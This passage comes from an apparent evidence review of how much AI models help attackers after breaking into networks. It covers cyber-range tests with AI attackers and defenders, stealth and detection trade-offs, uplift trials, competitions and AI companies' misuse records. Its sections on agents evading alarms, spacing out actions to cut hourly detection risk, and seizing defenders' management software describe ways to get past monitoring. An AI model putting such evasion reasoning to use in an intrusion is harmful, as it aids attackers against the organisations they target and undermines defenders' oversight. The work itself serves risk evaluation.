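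Two studies led by the security company Alias Robotics add defenders that respond. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders, which is the first of the two baselines a fair test needs. On two networks, one with six machines and one with thirty, the most effective defence cut the attacker's captures from 100% to zero. On a military-style range, the attacker went from taking over all 16 machines to none. On a company-style range, it progressed three times more slowly and took over 45% fewer machines.

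The AI defenders in these tests watched for intruders, but they also hardened the machines, and in one arrangement a single defender had full control of every machine in the network. When the attacker failed, the defender may have caught it or may only have fixed the weaknesses it needed. The drop to zero is therefore weak evidence that the attacker was bad at hiding. A real security team can also seldom change every machine within minutes, because the changes might stop people working.

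The company-style range also shows why time to detection can mislead. A small model made by Alias Robotics detected the attacker ten times faster than a frontier model did in the same role. But it failed to change the stolen credentials and locked itself out of its own systems. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

The second study, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), gave some attackers instructions that favoured stealth. It had Claude Opus 4.6 imitate five state-backed hacking groups, including one known for staying quietly in networks for a long time and others known for speed or destruction. Each attack faced one of two AI defenders on one of two ranges, a company network or a military network. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, and all ten on the military network failed or ended in stalemate. In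 eight of the ten successful attacks, the attacker took over the endpoint management software the defenders were using.

Which group the attacker imitated made no difference to who won, but this is weak evidence that stealth is useless. Balassone and colleagues ran each of the twenty combinations of five groups, two defenders and two ranges only once. They also counted an attack as a success if it took over the whole Windows domain or at least three machines, however noisy it was, and recorded time to detection separately.

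The ten failures are also hard to interpret because the attackers had only about five and a half hours. In the group's earlier work, an unopposed attacker needed roughly 48 hours in total to take over a military-style range. Balassone and colleagues reply that more time would have changed nothing, since the attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating the same scans. That may be right, but a five-and-a-half-hour run with the defenders switched off would have tested it directly.

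Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest here, because it sells the small defensive model, and its partner in both studies sells cyber ranges.

### What AISI's own alarms noticed

All these tests used defences built for the experiment. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* instead describes a test on a copy of AISI's own cloud platform, with the same detection systems that protect the live version. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that a researcher should not see. One model found a way to do this by chaining five steps, at a cost of under £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route.

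A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines and regular scans of the cloud environment, flagged some of the agent's aggressive behaviour. The signs included unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other identities.

Because AISI had not built these alarms to make a test easier or harder, the case study is probably the most realistic evidence on detection so far. However, it covers only one organisation, and AISI does not report the number of alerts or the time to detection. AISI also does not say whether the advanced system noticed the five-step attack itself or only failed attempts around it. This matters because an alert about a failed attempt might not lead defenders to the route that worked. The basic system raised no alerts, but that may reflect its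 own weakness more than the agent's stealth, since a clumsy human might have got past it too.

### Whether noisy agents could be quiet

Most of these tests don't show that stealth is beyond current models, because the agents had no reason to be quiet. Liu and colleagues told their agents to "iterate aggressively", to prefer reaching more machines over gaining full control of one, and to use as much of their 500-step budget as possible. An agent that followed these instructions well would be noisy even if it were capable of stealth.

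Testers could separate the two explanations by running the same model on the same network with three sets of instructions: one that doesn't mention detection, one that asks the model to avoid it, and one that also says the run will end if a defender notices. A sharp fall in alerts per completed step under the second or third set would mean the model could avoid most of the noise when instructed to, while little or no fall would mean it couldn't.

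Irregular's evasion challenges require the model to avoid detection, and GPT-6 Astra still fails them about half the time, which suggests some real limit on its ability to evade defences. But the challenges test the model alone. Zorz notes that, according to AISI, a human steering the agent could improve its results on Zero Energy. Someone who knows which actions attract attention could hold the agent back at those points and let it do the rest. An agent that is easily detected could therefore give more uplift to an expert than to a beginner, who wouldn't know when to intervene.

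Telling agents to keep quiet may not help them avoid detection, because quiet work is slow. An intruder who makes fewer attempts and spaces them out stays in the network longer, which gives defenders more time to notice. Working quietly therefore helps only if it cuts the hourly risk of detection by a larger factor than it lengthens the attack. With the invented 5% hourly risk, an attack of 15.4 hours goes unnoticed about 45% of the time. If working quietly tripled the time and halved the hourly risk, that chance would fall to 31%. If it tripled the time but cut the hourly risk to 1%, the chance would rise to 63%.

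This trade-off limits a ransomware gang more than a spy, because the gang wants to be paid soon and may not mind being noticed once the files are locked. It may also limit AI agents less than people, since an idle agent uses hardly any computing, while a human team draws salaries as it waits. Evaluations with a one-hour or two-hour limit can hide this advantage, because an agent that chose to wait would run out of time and score badly.

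### How much depends on the defender

How stealthy an attacker appears depends partly on the defenders. SOC Prime's *Two SOCs, Two Outcomes* (2026) describes red team assessments that CISA ran at two organisations at the same time. One failed to notice lateral movement or the complete takeover of its domain, while the other spotted and contained the first footholds. An AI agent would have looked very stealthy if it had attacked only the first organisation, but might have looked hopeless at the second.

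The same difficulty affects research on AI defenders. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) found that reported results still depend on particular scenarios and on assumptions about what activity the detection systems can record. It is not yet known whether the results would hold in networks with different monitoring.

Evasion rates depend on the defenders, which is a strong reason not to quote a single rate for a model but a weaker reason not to test evasion at all. Evaluators already grade exploitation tasks by difficulty, and they could grade defences too, from basic software with nobody watching to a well-staffed team that responds at once. This dependence also affects comparisons between models less than it affects absolute rates. Irregular's 52% may not apply to any particular company, but both models faced the same kind of challenges, and the newer one did no better.

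## Trials with human participants

Only a trial with a control group measures uplift directly, and few researchers have run one for offensive cyber work. The largest trial, which RAND ran for AISI, found little reliable uplift over whole attacks. It provides much less evidence about the post-compromise stages, because so few participants completed the harder attacks.

### RAND's randomised trial

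*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people who attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, gave half of them access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half worked without AI. The trial focused on attackers below expert level, so it compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in security. The challenges covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

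Participants worked through three end-to-end attack chains, each a series of questions. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Almost no one finished the harder chains, with or without AI. In every skill tier, the estimated uplift in chain completion was generally not statistically significant.

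That does not show that AI had no effect, because a trial of this size can miss quite large effects. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and about half of them finished a chain. The gap between the two groups would have to be about 22 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The true effect would have to be over 30 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An 18-point gain would be below both thresholds, though it would matter a great deal in practice.

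The evidence that novices gain more than technical people is even weaker. If AI helped both equally, groups of that size would still show a 13-point difference in uplift by chance about 40% of the time.

Novices got the most uplift on the first questions in the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than it improved their work throughout. Taken at face value, this counts against the claim that evaluations undercount help with later stages, because it suggests AI helps most at the start.

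The models' safeguards probably reduced the measured benefit of AI. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker with an unrestricted model might gain more. Refusals could also distort the comparison between stages if models refuse more often when a request clearly involves a machine that someone has broken into.

### How drop-out hides a late effect

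The onboarding result has another possible explanation. In an end-to-end trial, everyone attempts the first question, but only people who succeed early get a fair try at the later ones. Suppose 80 people attempt an attack with AI and 80 without it, and each person must gain a foothold and then reach the objective from there. In both groups, 20% gain a foothold. Of those, 50% reach the objective without AI and 75% reach it with AI.

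| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 80 |
| Gain a foothold | 16 | 16 |
| Go on to reach the objective | 8 | 12 |
| Success over the whole attack | 10% | 15% |
| Successes if all 80 had started from a foothold | 40 | 60 |

The trial would find an uplift of five percentage points, which is far from statistically significant, even though AI raised the chance of a successful attack by half. Comparing only the people who gained a foothold doesn't help much, because with 16 in each group, a gap as wide as 12 successes against 8 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. If everyone had started from a foothold, the result would have been 60 successes against 40, and a gap that wide would arise by chance only about once in 500 trials.

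This example treats everyone as equally able. In practice, the people who get through the early stages tend to be more skilled and may need the least help. Suppose each group has 40 skilled people, of whom 70% gain a foothold, and 40 novices, of whom 5% do. From a foothold, skilled people reach the objective 80% of the time with or without AI, while AI raises the novices' rate from 10% to 50%. If everyone started from a foothold, AI would raise the overall success rate by 20 points. But 28 of the 30 people in each group who gain one are skilled, so the rate measured in the trial would rise only from 75% to 78%.

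If AI also helps novices get started, as RAND's results suggest, the comparison can get the direction of AI's effect wrong. For example, if AI raises the novices' foothold rate from 5% to 50%, 20 novices join the 28 skilled people in the second part. If half of those novices then fail, the AI group's success rate there drops to 67.5%, below the 75% of the group without AI. AI would seem to make people worse at the later work, even though it had made novices five times as likely to succeed at it.

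RAND's speed figures also come from a selected group, the participants who completed a challenge. Among them, novices finished 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. If AI enabled some slower participants to finish who would otherwise have failed, these ratios understate the time it saved.

An older trial at Meta shows the problem at one post-compromise stage, privilege escalation. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) gave 62 Meta employees an hour for one hacking challenge without AI, then an hour for a similar one with Llama 3 405B. Half were offensive security experts and half were technical staff from other fields. The researchers counted how many phases each person completed, from reconnaissance through finding and exploiting a flaw to privilege escalation.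 With AI, novices completed 22% more phases and experts 6% fewer, but neither change was significant.

No novice completed every phase in either hour. Privilege escalation is the last phase listed, so the novices' success rate for it was presumably zero in both hours. We therefore can't tell much about whether AI would have helped them with it if they had done better in the earlier phases. The overall figures combine the phases, so they don't show how AI affected the experts' privilege escalation either. Everyone worked without AI first. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that in the second hour, people may have used what they learned in the first, and some may have rushed more. Having half the participants start with AI would have balanced these effects.

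### Starting participants from a foothold

AISI's ranges avoid the drop-out problem by giving the model access to the network at the start. Testers could do the same in a human trial by giving every participant the same compromised machine, account and permissions, then deciding at random who gets AI from that point on. Everyone would then provide evidence about the later stages, whatever their skill at breaking in. If many people got stuck at the next step, testers could move them on after a fixed time so that everyone attempted every stage.

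The set-up is also realistic for some attackers, since a criminal who buys access starts with a foothold. But it would miss any benefit that carries over from the earlier stages. For example, someone who used AI to break in may have learned things about the network that make it easier to move through. Measuring this carry-over would require many more participants, because it would take four groups: one with AI throughout, one with AI only before the foothold, one with AI only after it, and one without AI.

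By early December 2026, no published trial appears to have isolated a post-compromise stage in this way, and no newer randomised trial of offensive cyber work appears to have followed RAND's. Researchers can study people inside a network, so that isn't the obstacle. IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR2* (2025) describes an experiment in which the US intelligence research agency gave 20 red team members access to a simulated company network for two eight-hour days each. It aimed to record how skilled attackers behave and make decisions, not to test AI.

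Twenty people would be too few for a simple comparison of success rates. With ten in each group, a difference of eight successes to three would still not be statistically significant. Testers could get more information from each participant by recording how many machines they reached, how long each move took and how many alerts they set off.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), and several suggested scoring the parts of a complex task separately to keep useful information. A biology trial shows why this can help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together modelled a longer workflow. AI produced no significant uplift on the trial's main measure but a modest benefit at intermediate steps, according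 to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Separate scores would not have helped in Meta's novice trial, though, because a stage that nobody passes scores zero with or without AI.

Even a trial that starts at the right point in an intrusion can be unrealistic. Paskov and colleagues interviewed an expert working on a cyber study who worried that its lab environments didn't represent real networks well enough for the uplift to mean much. The expert had also noticed a model refusing more requests after an update, although its name hadn't changed. In a trial lasting several months, such a change would mean that early and late participants had used different tools.

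### From chatbots to agents

RAND's results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only to deal with processes that had stopped responding. The people in the original trial had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, and almost none finished the harder chains.

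Both the models and the way of using them had changed. A person with a chatbot has to describe the problem, understand the answer, carry it out and report back what happened, and can make a mistake at any step. An agent runs the commands itself and sees the results. RAND's retest can't show which change mattered more. To find out, RAND would also have had to run the 2025 models as agents and let people use the 2026 models as chatbots.

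A student hacking competition suggests how much human users can limit an AI's performance. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 participants who could use an AI assistant during a 24-hour event, and separately ran AI agents on the same 17 new challenges. The best of twelve agent set-ups would have come second, at a cost of $96. Poor prompts and missing context often held the human teams back more than the model's reasoning did. Novices tended to write vague prompts, and some kept asking until they got an answer that might work.

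However, Tang and colleagues found that all the agent designs did about equally badly with weaker models. The study had no group without AI, and it compared the human teams with the best of several agents, which slightly favors the agents.

The retest measures autonomous capability, not uplift, but the original trial provides a rough comparison because its control group attempted the same challenges. Almost nobody in that group finished the harder chains, while the agent finished them all. Differences between the two studies are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Uplift on those chains, including any later steps they contain, is therefore probably very large for a novice who can install Claude Code and get it to cooperate.

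It is less certain how many novices would manage this, because RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves and may, for example, have recognised a stalled process more quickly than a beginner would. The retest is also weak evidence about professionals, who might have solved the challenges anyway and only saved time. Nor does it show how much of the uplift came at each stage. The chains were too hard in the original trial to reveal late effects, and they are now too easy, since nearly everyone with an agent might finish them in a new trial. The differences between stages would then be hidden again.

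One incident in the retest is directly relevant to post-compromise work. A model found what a different model had left behind in an earlier attack on the same system, and used it to save time and money. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents could exploit real systems in the same way if defenders had only partly cleaned up after an earlier intrusion. At least one run therefore didn't begin on a clean system, so its time and cost are too low for an attack from scratch.

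Sperisen and colleagues conclude that evaluations need active defenders, partly because AI may also be helping defenders. The case for including them has grown stronger since June, because OpenAI's models have taken over AISI's hardened but unstaffed range without human help, as Zorz reported.

Trial results in biology can also go out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models were more accurate. A trial that finds no significant uplift may therefore be right about the models it tested but a poor guide to the models in use when it is published.

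### Teams that chose to use AI

Competitions involve far more people than trials do, but the participants decide for themselves whether to use AI. The largest comparison comes from a 72-hour event in November 2025, run by the training company Hack The Box. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of its 36 challenges. Some 73.3% of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the others. (The briefing also gives the first figure as 87 teams out of 120, which would be 72.5%.)

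Its headline result is that AI-assisted teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human teams. This figure averages the ratios for individual challenges, so a challenge solved by 5% of AI-assisted teams and 1% of human teams counts as much as one solved by 50% and 10%. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the gap was much smaller, with AI-assisted teams solving 27% of challenges and human teams 16%. A good part of the advantage therefore came from more AI-assisted teams getting started at all, which resembles RAND's onboarding effect.

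The results by difficulty also depend on whether the advantage of AI-assisted teams is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The ratio was 2.4 on very easy challenges, peaked at 3.89 on medium ones and fell to 2.97 on hard ones. The gap was about 24 percentage points on very easy challenges and 14 on easy ones. The ratio is the better guide to a longer attack in which every step has to succeed.

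Hack The Box also reports that the ratio shrank to 1.69 among the top 5% of teams, and concludes that AI gives elite teams speed more than new capability. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. But comparing only the top teams by results shrinks the gap almost automatically, because they have all solved many challenges. Sorting teams by skill measured before the event would have been a fairer test.

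Even the speed advantage is uncertain for ordinary teams. The briefing puts AI-assisted teams 43% ahead overall by median solving time, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that they were slightly slower on average. Both could be true if a minority of teams got badly stuck. That would fit the company's web article *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, which shares the briefing's title and says that lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

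The main doubt is whether stronger teams were more likely to use AI. At Hack The Box's 2026 competition for company teams, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents, and Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, observed that the people who brought AI were those who least needed its help. Hack The Box acknowledges in *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results. If stronger teams were also quicker to adopt AI in 2025, the 3.2 overstates AI's effect.

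*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a single novice for almost a year and compared the results the novice got with an AI agent framework to those of 29 earlier competitors. The study can show how one person learned to work with the tool, but not how much a typical novice would gain.

None of this competition evidence separates the stages of an intrusion. Hack The Box sorts its challenges into fields such as forensics, blockchain and secure coding, and AI's advantage ranged from 1.68 times in forensics to 5.15 times in secure coding. Such a large difference between fields is a reason to expect uplift to vary between stages too, but it doesn't show whether lateral movement or persistence would be near the top or bottom of the range.

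## What AI companies' misuse records show

People in trials and competitions have agreed to take part and attack practice systems, but AI companies can see what real attackers ask the companies' own models to do. Anthropic has published the most detailed record so far. Most of the attackers in it wanted help writing and hiding malware, and only about one in fifteen used AI for lateral movement.

This could mean that evaluators miss little by testing lateral movement less than exploitation. The misuse records are weak evidence for that, because many of these attackers may never have broken into a network.

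### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic banned more accounts over the year, but the researchers kept only those with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. They summarised what each account had done and matched the techniques in the summary to ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

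According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which uses eleven months of the same data, Anthropic recorded an observation both when attackers had Claude write code for a technique and when Claude carried out a technique as an agent. A beginner who asked for a script and a spy whose agent ran the same technique inside a victim's network would each add one observation.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts.

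| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known threats, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's ability to enable the requested harm, and access through a coding agent or programming interface, which can automate actions |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential harm, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators |

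Claude grades the attacker's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. The total places each account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

The score doesn't measure uplift, because it ignores what the attacker could have done without Claude. For some accounts, a higher score may even go with less uplift, because technical skill raises the score and a skilled attacker probably needs the help less than a beginner does.

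### Hiding tools and working inside a network

The accounts differed greatly in how often they used AI for each kind of work.

| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Defence evasion of any kind | 84.4% |
| Malware development | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from the infected machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
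| Privilege escalation and impact | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Defence evasion usually counts as a post-compromise stage, but attackers can do much of it before an intrusion begins. Someone who asks Claude to make a program harder to recognise may not have chosen a victim yet. Attackers can also build the ability to disable defences into their malware in advance, though this sounds more like something done during an intrusion. At least 35% of the accounts sought help with both kinds of evasion (64.7 + 54.9 − 84.4). Guru and colleagues don't separate code written beforehand from actions taken during an intrusion.

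The same applies to collecting data. A data-stealing program runs after it reaches the victim's machine, but its developer writes it before then. "Post-compromise" therefore covers two different kinds of help in this record: help with building tools that will hide, disable defences or gather files, which is common, and help with deciding what to do next inside a network, which is rare.

Lateral movement, which belongs mostly to the live work, made up 0.7% of observations, or about 97 observations from 54 accounts. That is fewer than two per account, while the average account had about 17 observations of all kinds. Evasion had at least twelve times as many observations as lateral movement. Part of that gap comes from the catalogue, since version 16.1 listed about five times as many evasion techniques as lateral movement techniques, but this can't explain all of it.

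The 6.5% may also leave out some of the help that makes lateral movement possible, because that help is counted under other tactics. Suppose the group that broke into the building-supplies distributor had used AI to find the administrator's password on the clerk's laptop and work out which servers it would open. Guru and colleagues would probably have recorded this as credential access and discovery. Only the login to the file server would have counted as lateral movement, and the group could easily have done that without AI.

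Guru and colleagues also found relatively little use of AI against cloud infrastructure or the central account systems of Windows networks, both common targets in real attacks. AgentCyberRange leaves out the same two areas, so neither the benchmark nor the misuse record provides much evidence about how far AI can help attackers there.

The profile supports testing evasion more strongly than testing lateral movement. Evasion was the most common tactic among the accounts, yet only two of the thirteen suites in the earlier map require it. Existing evasion tests may also measure the wrong skill. The attackers in Anthropic's record most often wanted to disguise a file or program, while Irregular's challenges test whether a model can avoid alerting a monitor. GPT-6 Astra's 52% on those challenges doesn't show how well it would disguise a file or program.

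### The claimed shift to later stages

Anthropic's public summary makes a stronger claim about change over time than the full study does. The summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that attackers' use of AI shifted from gaining access towards activity inside a system. Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of AI for account discovery (finding valid accounts in a compromised network) rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. In the full study, Guru and colleagues add that automated exfiltration rose by 6.2% and developing attack tools fell by 12%. But they call the shift "subtle" and write that the concentration on early stages remained stable all year.

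These statements are compatible if the changes were small. A technique that makes up 2% of observations can grow by 8.9% and still make up only about 2.2%. The overall profile would look almost the same, and most attackers would still use AI to prepare.

The weight these changes deserve depends on whether the percentages are relative increases or percentage-point increases. Guru and colleagues describe an increase in "occurrences", which suggests a relative rise in a count. An 8.9% rise in account discovery could then be, for example, from 200 occurrences in the first half to 218 in the second, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly 40% of the time. If they instead meant that the share of accounts using account discovery rose by 8.9 percentage points, say from 20% to about 29%, a gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000, given 416 accounts in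 each half.

Even then, the choice of examples would be a problem, because with 482 techniques to compare, some will rise and others fall by chance. A fairer test would compare the two halves of the year by the share of accounts that used AI for any live work inside a network.

Risk ratings changed much more. Guru and colleagues rated 33.5% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half and 56.1% in the second. They attribute the rise partly to more attackers asking for help with live operations, and say better detection may also have contributed.

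Nearly all of the accounts above the low tier were rated medium. Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in its version of the data, at most seven, were high or critical. A small change in score may have moved many accounts across the line between low and medium. Assuming scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about six points out of 100 would raise the share above the low tier from 33.5% to 56.1%.

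Lateral movement cannot account for the whole increase. If the two halves had equal numbers of accounts, the increase is about 94 accounts, but only 54 used AI for lateral movement in the entire year. Other live techniques, such as stealing credentials, may have contributed. But Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement, credential theft and similar activities carry the most weight in their scoring. If more accounts asked for such help, the scores would rise automatically, so they are not independent evidence of a shift to later stages.

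This also weakens the study's finding that lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 overall, but part of that gap may come from how Anthropic scores the technique. To test one possible source of circularity, Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score, and the ranking of accounts hardly changed (rank correlation 0.96). They report no similar check that removes the weight given to later techniques.

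Two other explanations for the rise look less likely. If Anthropic had gathered more detail on each account in the second half, the number of techniques per account should have risen, but the median was 16 in both halves. A move from chat to coding agents could have added points, since agents score higher on that part of the scale, but Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk among accounts that used only chat, only the programming interface or only coding agents.

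Changes in the models and classifiers are harder to rule out. A more capable model could enable more harm from the same request, which would raise an account's score even if attackers had not changed their behaviour. Updated safety classifiers could also give the same activity a higher impact score. Anthropic could separate these effects from a real change among attackers by rescoring both halves with the same classifiers and the same assumed model capability.

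### What Google and OpenAI report

Google's record has a similar emphasis on early work, but Google doesn't publish a count of accounts by stage. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had become more productive in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development at the end of 2025. The May edition lists 13 ATT&CK techniques that AI directly helped attackers carry out. Six involve developing or obtaining resources such as malware and exploits, three involve reconnaissance, two involve evasion, one involves initial access, and one involves command and control. None involve lateral movement, privilege escalation or persistence.

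The ATT&CK table counts techniques, not attackers, and it leaves out a case of persistence from the same edition. Google describes Android malware called PROMPTSPY, which uses Gemini while running, partly to help it stay active on the phone. Google lists PROMPTSPY in a separate table based on MITRE's catalogue of AI-related attacks.

Google's evidence on evasion agrees better with Anthropic's. The May edition describes two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain AI-generated decoy code that makes their purpose harder to recognise. As in most of Anthropic's cases, the attackers seem to have used AI to prepare a disguised tool in advance.

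By September, Google was describing more live use. The next edition of the tracker covers misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools. Morris reports in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that this edition includes attackers who used models to solve problems after a compromise and to analyse stolen information. In one case, an attacker who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot to set up a mass credential-theft campaign in under six hours. The agent ran the scanning and fixed faults without constant human input.

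That case took place after a compromise, but it wasn't lateral movement in the usual sense. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attacker stole thousands of third-party credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* adds that the traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's own addresses. The attacker used the first victim's systems as a base for attacking other organisations. The same activity was post-compromise at the first victim and an attempt at initial access at the others, so a table of misuse by stage would need a rule for counting it.

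OpenAI's reports from June and October 2026 concern propaganda, so they provide no evidence about the stages of a network intrusion. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian operation and an Iranian one.

### Requests, results and alternatives

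A company can more easily see what an attacker asks its model to do than what happens afterwards. If Claude writes a program meant to avoid detection, Anthropic may never learn whether the attacker used it or whether the victim's security software caught it. The impact part of the risk score therefore includes potential harm, which makes the score less useful as evidence that attacks succeeded.

Verizon compared Anthropic's data on AI-assisted initial access with what happened in real breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques, and exploitation of vulnerabilities 32%. Yet phishing's share of real breaches had barely changed in several years, and Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. If so, how often people use AI for a technique is a poor measure of how much the AI helps.

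The comparison is rough. Verizon's breach data covers November 2024 to October 2025, so it overlaps with its version of Anthropic's data for only eight months. Phishing's share of breaches can also stay constant while the number of phishing breaches grows, if other breaches grow at the same rate. Exploitation became a more common way in, but the figures don't show how much of that increase AI caused.

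It is even harder to tell what attackers would have done without Claude. To estimate how unusual their requests were, Verizon counted how many known malicious programs already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concludes that AI mostly helps attackers automate and scale up familiar methods.

This suggests that an experienced attacker could often have found another tool, and that AI mainly saved time. It is weaker evidence about beginners, who may not know where to get one of those 55 programs or how to adapt it. A count of programs also doesn't measure help with judgement, such as choosing which machine to enter next.

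Anthropic argues that AI can now carry out post-compromise work for less sophisticated attackers. As evidence that skill now matters less, it reports that the least-skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. These averages don't show that the two groups got help with the same stages of an intrusion. A beginner's 16 techniques could all be for preparation, while an expert's 20 could include several used inside a network. Both groups used Claude, so the figures don't compare them with attackers who worked without it.

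### Accounts that the record misses

The record includes only attackers Anthropic caught, and its chance of catching them probably varies by stage of the intrusion. A request to disguise malware looks suspicious by itself, while a request for help connecting to another server may look like an administrator's normal work, particularly if the attacker presents it that way.

A modest difference in detection could put the true share well above or below 6.5%. If Anthropic caught accounts that used AI for lateral movement half as often as other accounts, the true share would be about 12%. If it caught them a fifth as often, the share would be about 26%. These accounts could also be overrepresented, because a long intrusion leaves more evidence and may attract more attention from investigators. If they were twice as likely as other accounts to enter the study, the true share would be about 3%.

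One attacker may also use several accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that hackers linked to China were using software to pool AI accounts, including accounts for Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models. Others tried to automate opening and cancelling paid accounts. An attacker who spread one intrusion over three accounts might use only one for lateral movement. Anthropic would then record lateral movement in a third of the accounts, even though the one attacker behind them had used AI for it. A shared account could have the opposite effect by making several people's activities look like one person's.

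The attacker may also use another company's model or run an open-weight one. Google has high confidence that criminals used AI to find and write an exploit for a previously unknown flaw that let attackers bypass two-factor authentication, but it doesn't believe they used Gemini. A record based only on Gemini accounts would have missed this case. Google found it because its threat researchers also study attackers' tools.

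Open-weight models could be especially attractive for work inside a network, because intruders can run them on their own machines. An intruder who sends a victim's internal files to Claude gives Anthropic evidence of the crime and perhaps a chance to stop it. In July 2026, the strongest open-weight models were still worse than the best closed models at getting through AISI's cyber range, so attackers would have had to give up some capability for privacy. AI companies can't tell from their account records how many attackers made that trade.

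### Why so few accounts used AI for lateral movement

Most of these attackers may not have needed to move between machines, which could explain the 6.5%. More than half the accounts used AI to collect data from an infected machine. A criminal who sells passwords from thousands of home computers can make money without entering a company network. If most accounts belonged to people like this, more help with lateral movement would make little difference to them.

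A small share of accounts would still be a poor reason for evaluators to ignore the stage, because it gives every account the same weight. An evaluator worried about severe harm cares more about a few attackers who could shut down a hospital network than about hundreds who steal passwords from single machines, so the 54 accounts might matter more than the other 778 combined.

Attackers who needed lateral movement may instead have already known how to do it. Fewer than 12 accounts used AI for the standard remote-login services that administrators and intruders both rely on. Someone with a valid password and some experience doesn't need an AI model to log in to a server. If this explains the low figure, AI would give professionals little help with lateral movement beyond speed. It could still help a beginner who had bought access to a company's network and didn't know what to do next.

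Verizon's findings count against a simple version of this explanation. The attackers regularly asked Claude for help with techniques that dozens of existing programs could already perform, so the availability of other tools evidently didn't stop them from using AI. The explanation therefore has to depend on the attackers' own skill at lateral movement. Guru and colleagues could test it by comparing the shares of skilled and unskilled accounts that sought help with lateral movement, but Anthropic's summary compares the two groups only by number of techniques.

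Many attackers may also have failed before they needed help inside a network, like the people who dropped out early in RAND's trial. Bans make the problem worse, because an attacker whom Anthropic catches writing malware can't return to the same account for help later. If only 100 of the 832 accounts belonged to attackers who had gained a foothold in a company, 54 would be more than half of them, which would suggest strong demand for help at this stage. If 500 did, 54 would be about 11%, which would suggest fairly weak demand. Both cases are consistent with the published 6.5%.

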